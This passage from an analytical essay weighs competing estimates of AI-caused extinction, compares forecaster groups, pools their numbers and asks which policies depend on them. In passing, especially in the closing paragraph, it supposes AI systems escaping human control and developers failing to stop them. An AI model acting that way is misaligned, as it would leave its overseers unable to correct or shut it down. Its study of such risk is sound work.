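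But they greatly overestimated how much the public's concern would rise in 2025. They may have found the subject alarming and assumed that others soon would too. An older set of Metaculus questions, from 2019 and 2020, was answered by a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. They scored better on numerical questions than forecasters in the later tournament, but the questions were different, and nobody has separated the safety experts' forecasts from the rest.

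Heads of AI companies mostly make their predictions in interviews, and nobody scores those predictions for accuracy. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025. By then the best system still failed more than a quarter of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later AI was writing far less than 90% of code in general, though Amodei had not said whose code he meant.

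Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the opposite mistake. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that no system trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In these three cases, the leaders who name high risks overestimated AI progress, while the one who dismisses the risk underestimated it. But people remember striking mistakes better than dull successes, so a few quotations don't show how accurate a leader's forecasts have been overall. Leaders who need investors also have a reason to promise fast progress, whatever they think of the dangers.

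### From slow progress to low risk

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress. This would mean that they also underestimate extinction risk only if their low risk estimates depend on their expectation of slow progress, faster progress makes extinction more likely, and no other mistakes pushed their risk estimates too high.

The first condition is partly true. At the end of the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive by 2070. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compares this with the result of researcher Ajeya Cotra's model, which uses trends in computing to estimate when such AI will arrive. With the superforecasters' own forecasts as inputs, the model gives about 35%, so they evidently rejected its reasoning.

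How much this matters depends on what they thought would happen if such AI arrived. Their median for extinction by 2100 was 0.225% in the follow-up survey and 1% on the assumption of AGI by 2070. If one person held all these median views, and treated AGI and transformative AI as the same thing, their estimate without AGI by 2070 would be about 0.19%. Raising the chance of AGI from 3.75% to 35% would then give

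0.35 × 1% + 0.65 × 0.19% ≈ 0.47%

The estimate would roughly double. Even certainty that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise it only to 1%, so any larger correction would require a different view of what powerful AI would do.

Machine learning researchers' answers offer a natural test of the second condition. In 2023 they expected human-level machines much sooner than they had in 2022, yet their median risk estimate stayed at 5%. Either they did not think an earlier arrival made disaster more likely, or they did not connect the two questions. Few seem to have raised their estimates on the grounds that less time to prepare means more danger, though that would be a reasonable view.

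The standard reply to this argument is that predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting whether it will cause a catastrophe. A score on the MATH benchmark is evidence of what AI can do, but not of what an AI system will try to do, whether its developers can stop it, or how governments will respond. A forecaster who was badly wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad could still be right that people will keep control of AI.

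This reply is logically sound, but it is a weaker defense of the superforecasters than it might seem. Many of them argued that AI would take much longer to become dangerous, which is partly a claim about capability. Forecasters also failed to foresee how much AI could help with biological weapons, an ability that could lead fairly directly to mass death. The reply applies equally to the other side, because correctly predicting fast progress does not show that someone understands how powerful AI systems will behave.

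The lack of an AI catastrophe so far also doesn't show which group forecasts the risk more accurately. The XPT's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of one by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.01%. If none happens by then, the experts' Brier score on that question will be only about 0.00001 worse.

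## Whose numbers deserve more weight?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, so anyone who favours one group's estimate has to rely on other evidence, such as the group's skill at forecasting other events or its knowledge of AI.

### The case for and against each group

Superforecasters are the only group selected for their forecasting accuracy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject all such estimates, but would choose forecasters over AI experts if they had to rely on someone. They cite research in which subject experts did worse than forecasters trained to combine different kinds of information and correct for their own biases.

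Superforecasters earned their record mainly on questions that resolve quickly and have plenty of precedents, so it is least informative about whether AI will kill everyone, which they doubt. In the XPT, they also underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. They do, however, expect serious accidents. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely AI was to cause, by 2050, an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median answer was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

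Machine learning researchers know how AI systems work, and more of them have answered than any other group of specialists. The broad sample makes 5% a good measure of what the field thinks, but the field could still be wrong, since few of its members have practised forecasting and many had hardly thought about the question. Their technical knowledge also covers only part of the problem, and may not help them predict how governments would respond to a dangerous system. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace recommends treating the survey's results as rough estimates that call for urgent further analysis, not as exact numbers to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply question a lot of researchers and publish the totals.

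Safety researchers have probably studied the question longest, which seems to matter because they know counterarguments that most survey respondents probably do not. In an account of his own reading, Timothy Gowers describes the debate as layers, with the arguments that occur to people straight away at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and the replies to those replies higher still. He writes that until recently his own arguments against worrying came from the bottom layer.

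But selection has also shaped this group more than any other, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. People can also know the arguments without accepting them. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could summarise the case for worry well but remained unconvinced.

Heads of AI companies see new models before the public does. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. The leaders' forecasts of near-term AI progress therefore deserve a good deal of weight. Their risk estimates deserve less, because they have money at stake and because offhand remarks are easy to misreport.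 Even the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, though he had mentioned neither extinction nor a deadline.

The public lacks expertise in AI, and its estimate of the risk fell sharply when researchers changed the question's format. But because the public would bear the risk, it has authority on the separate question of how much risk is acceptable. People can refuse a 1% chance of dying in exchange for faster economic growth without understanding neural networks.

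### How three informed people used the estimates

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Ezra Karger about the XPT, had expected to trust the superforecasters. When their estimates turned out to be lower than Rodriguez's own, at least for some risks, Rodriguez felt inclined to trust the experts instead. Others comparing these groups may be tempted to do the same, but there is little point in consulting a group if they believe it only when it agrees with them.

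Karger's own views hardly changed either, according to Rodriguez and Harris. Karger sees a case for trusting superforecasters because of their track record, and for trusting experts if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it. But the two groups disagree about how fast AI will change the world, so a person has to take a side in that dispute before deciding which group to trust on it.

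Karger also declines to average the two groups' answers, because the truth may lie outside the range of both. Instead, Karger recommends working through a decision with each number, 0.3% and 3%. If both lead to the same decision, it doesn't matter which group is right. Otherwise, the decision-maker should be less confident in the decision. When the economist Matt Clancy studied whether the returns to science are still good after accounting for the dangers of new technology, the results changed a great deal depending on whose forecasts Clancy used.

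Scott Alexander admires good forecasters but has not adopted the superforecasters' number. In his 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published after the XPT results, he gave a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100, more than 50 times the superforecasters' median. The same essay praises the Samotsvety team, whose 17% forecasts come true about 17% of the time.

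Alexander thinks a knowledgeable scientist's probability is worth hearing for the same reason as a climatologist's belief in global warming. Neither is an argument, but each suggests that there are arguments that persuaded someone able to judge them. This is reasonable, but the comparison gives AI risk estimates too much credit, because climatologists agree about global warming, while the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio (who, according to Alexander, estimates a 20% chance of a global catastrophe) and Yann LeCun disagree widely about AI.

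Gowers tried to work through the arguments himself instead of choosing a group to follow. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who announced that he was moving into AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, had asked him to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he should be. In his October 2026 essay, he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, but he hopes to nudge readers towards taking the problem seriously.

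Gowers's experience is also a warning against doing without specialists. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill people. The recording was never released, and Gowers suspects that his arguments were too elementary to interest Yudkowsky. If a mathematician of his standing can miss the standard replies, so can other people who rely on a few hours of their own reasoning instead of years of work by others.

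### Combining the estimates

Someone who needs one number and doesn't want to choose a group can pool the estimates, which means combining them by a fixed rule. Suppose that the superforecasters' 0.38%, the machine learning researchers' 5% and the 25% from the 2026 summit of safety researchers all answered the same question, although they don't. The arithmetic mean is

(0.38% + 5% + 25%) / 3 ≈ 10.1%

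The median is 5%. A further option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 25% becomes 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.333. The other two estimates become 0.0526 and 0.00381. Multiplying the three and taking the cube root gives the pooled odds:

(0.00381 × 0.0526 × 0.333)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0406

These odds convert back to a probability of 0.0406 / 1.0406, or about 3.9%. The table shows how each result changes when one group is left out.

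| Groups in the pool | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10.1% | 5% | 3.9% |
| Without superforecasters | 15% | 15% | 11.7% |
| Without machine learning researchers | 12.7% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Without safety researchers | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.4% |

With all three groups included, the arithmetic mean is 2.6 times the geometric mean of odds. Leaving out the safety researchers divides the geometric mean by 2.8, and leaving out the superforecasters triples it. The choice of mean therefore matters about as much as excluding a whole group, though it usually gets much less attention. These figures give each group equal weight. If each group's median is instead weighted by its number of respondents, the arithmetic mean falls to 5.5%, because the machine learning researchers outnumber everyone else.

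The arithmetic mean is the right rule for someone who thinks that one of the three groups is correct and that each is equally likely to be. Each estimate then gets a weight of one third, and 0.38%, 5% and 25% average to 10.1%. High estimates dominate the result. The 25% alone contributes more than eight of the 10.1 percentage points, and the mean would still be 10% if the superforecasters had answered one in a million.

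The geometric mean of odds suits someone who sees each group as an imperfect judge of the same evidence, as likely to put the odds ten times too high as ten times too low. Another advantage is that if a discovery doubled every group's odds, the pooled odds would double too, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean's weakness is that very low estimates affect it strongly. A superforecaster median of one in a million would lower the pooled figure from 3.9% to about 0.26%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

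The median is sensible when there are many answers and some may be careless or extreme. With only three numbers, it discards nearly all the information. It would still be 5% even if the safety researchers had answered 90%.

No rule removes an error that every group shares. Shendruk objects that combining experts' predictions turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number", and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise see no reason for pooling to help if forecasters have the same biases. They are right about shared errors, but estimates that differ by a factor of 66 must also contain errors that are not shared, and pooling can reduce those. Karger's objection to averaging is harder to answer, since all three rules give a result between the lowest estimate and the highest.

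### The view that none of the numbers deserves weight

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take them seriously without seeing their evidence. They think governments should treat estimates of extinction from AI the same way. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes them a justification that reasonable people could not simply reject. They object to basing public policy on extinction forecasts, but not to making such forecasts as an academic exercise.

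Most risk estimates come from counting similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class. Car insurers, for example, use the accident records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by perhaps 20%. Political events are harder to classify. Before 2015, no country had left the eurozone, but a forecaster could still use failed negotiations or withdrawals from other treaties. As reference classes for AI risk, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these is evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

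A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a huge one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but this approach is far less certain than the physics of asteroids and does not address loss of control.

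That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster could support with a track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none could be long enough. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never gives a number below 1% and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would still take around 100 million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

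The example doesn't show that the existing estimates are too high, because a good record can also hide underestimates for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. Who bears the burden of proof has no bearing on how large the risk is. Others would put the burden on AI companies, just as governments require drug makers to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

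Shendruk's September 2026 article applies the argument to the estimates then in the news. Shendruk writes that when a well-known expert gives a p(doom), only the expert's reputation supports it, so readers have to trust the source instead of the method. Repeating the XPT with the same kind of participants would not help, because the new estimates would also be hunches. Shendruk argues that extinction figures distract people from harms like those in the AI Incident Database, a public record of more than 1,600 cases of harm or near misses involving AI, including fraud and blackmail with fake images. Those harms deserve attention, but they don't make extinction any less likely.

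### Replies to this view

Grace's reply that governments have to act on somebody's guess also applies when they do nothing. Whether a government regulates a technology or lets companies rush it, it is acting on a guess about whether the benefits outweigh the harms. If governments ignored all the numbers, their policies would still rest on guesses that nobody had acknowledged.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that their scepticism also applies to their own advice. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about a unique event. The reader asked how anyone can know that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader accepted their recommendation that policies should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, but thought this should also hold if the risk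 is high.

Alexander defends putting numbers on one-off events. A probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a biased coin if nobody knows which side the bias favours. Anyone who wants to know how much thought lies behind a number can ask. Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more loosely than those about elections, but considers a number the clearest way to express even a loosely held opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that putting a probability on a unique event is legitimate in principle. Their main objection is to basing policy on such numbers, so they disagree more with Grace than with Alexander.

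Smaller AI disasters might serve as a reference class. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which AI models forecast harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees an advantage in this, because people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones. But titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, and it would describe today's technology, not the future systems people fear.

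The dashboard's models put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, compared with the LEAP experts' 0.3% and 2%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. The same doubt applies to superforecasters. The models also presumably had access to the published human estimates, so their agreement with the experts is weak confirmation. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that human forecasters, too, might start from the XPT medians and adjust them only slightly.

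### Which decisions depend on the number

A precaution is worth taking if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction but might delay medicines or slow economic growth. Expressing that harm as an equivalent chance of extinction makes the two comparable. On this scale, a harm of 1% is as bad as losing 1% of about 8.2 billion people, or 82 million lives. The measure is worthwhile if the original risk of extinction is more than twice the harm it causes.

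| Cost of the measure | Worthwhile if the risk exceeds | At 0.38% | At 5% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 2% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 10% | No | No | Yes |

Inexpensive measures are worth taking whichever group's estimate is right. These probably include better security at AI companies, independent testing and more safety research, some of which would be useful even if AI could never cause extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies of this kind. Karger suspects that superforecasters and experts would agree on many such measures, such as making AI developers legally liable for harm, even though their estimates differ greatly.

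The choice of group matters for expensive measures, such as a long halt to the development of advanced AI. In the last row of the table, even the choice of pooling rule would decide the outcome, since the arithmetic mean of 10.1% is just above the threshold and the geometric mean of odds is well below it. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments could treat an estimate as low as 1% as grounds for drastic action, because it implies tens of millions of expected deaths.

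Some people also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. The loss then becomes so large that almost any risk above zero justifies almost any precaution, and the difference between 0.38% and 25% stops mattering. Few governments reason this way about other dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God.

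Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save that many whichever group's estimate is used, but the estimate affects how hard the reduction is to achieve. It would remove more than a quarter of the whole risk on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, but one part in 250 on the safety researchers' estimate of 25%. A project that instead removed a hundredth of whatever risk exists would save about 310,000 expected lives at 0.38%, 4.1 million at 5% and 20.5 million at 25%. Even 310,000 expected lives would justify a large research budget.

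For a decision about slowing AI down, the total risk matters less than how much slowing down would reduce it. LEAP's ninth round comes closest to measuring this. The median expert puts the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. Taken at face value, the eight-point difference amounts to at least 65 million expected deaths (0.08 × 820 million). However, worlds with slow and rapid progress could differ in other ways, so a policy that slowed AI down might not achieve the whole reduction.

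Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the related problem that estimates of AI risk have no baseline in which nobody acts. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out any attempt to deflect the asteroid, but AI companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. A low estimate of AI risk may therefore assume that people will take the danger seriously. If it does, it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason not to take the danger seriously.

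A single percentage also can't show which precautions to take. Harford retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about a large maker of mainframe computers. Its planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but had not considered whether it would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. An accurate total would not have helped them. Similarly, a 5% risk calls for vaccines and laboratory controls if it comes mostly from people using AI to make biological weapons, but for better ways to supervise and shut down AI systems if it comes mostly from those systems escaping human control.
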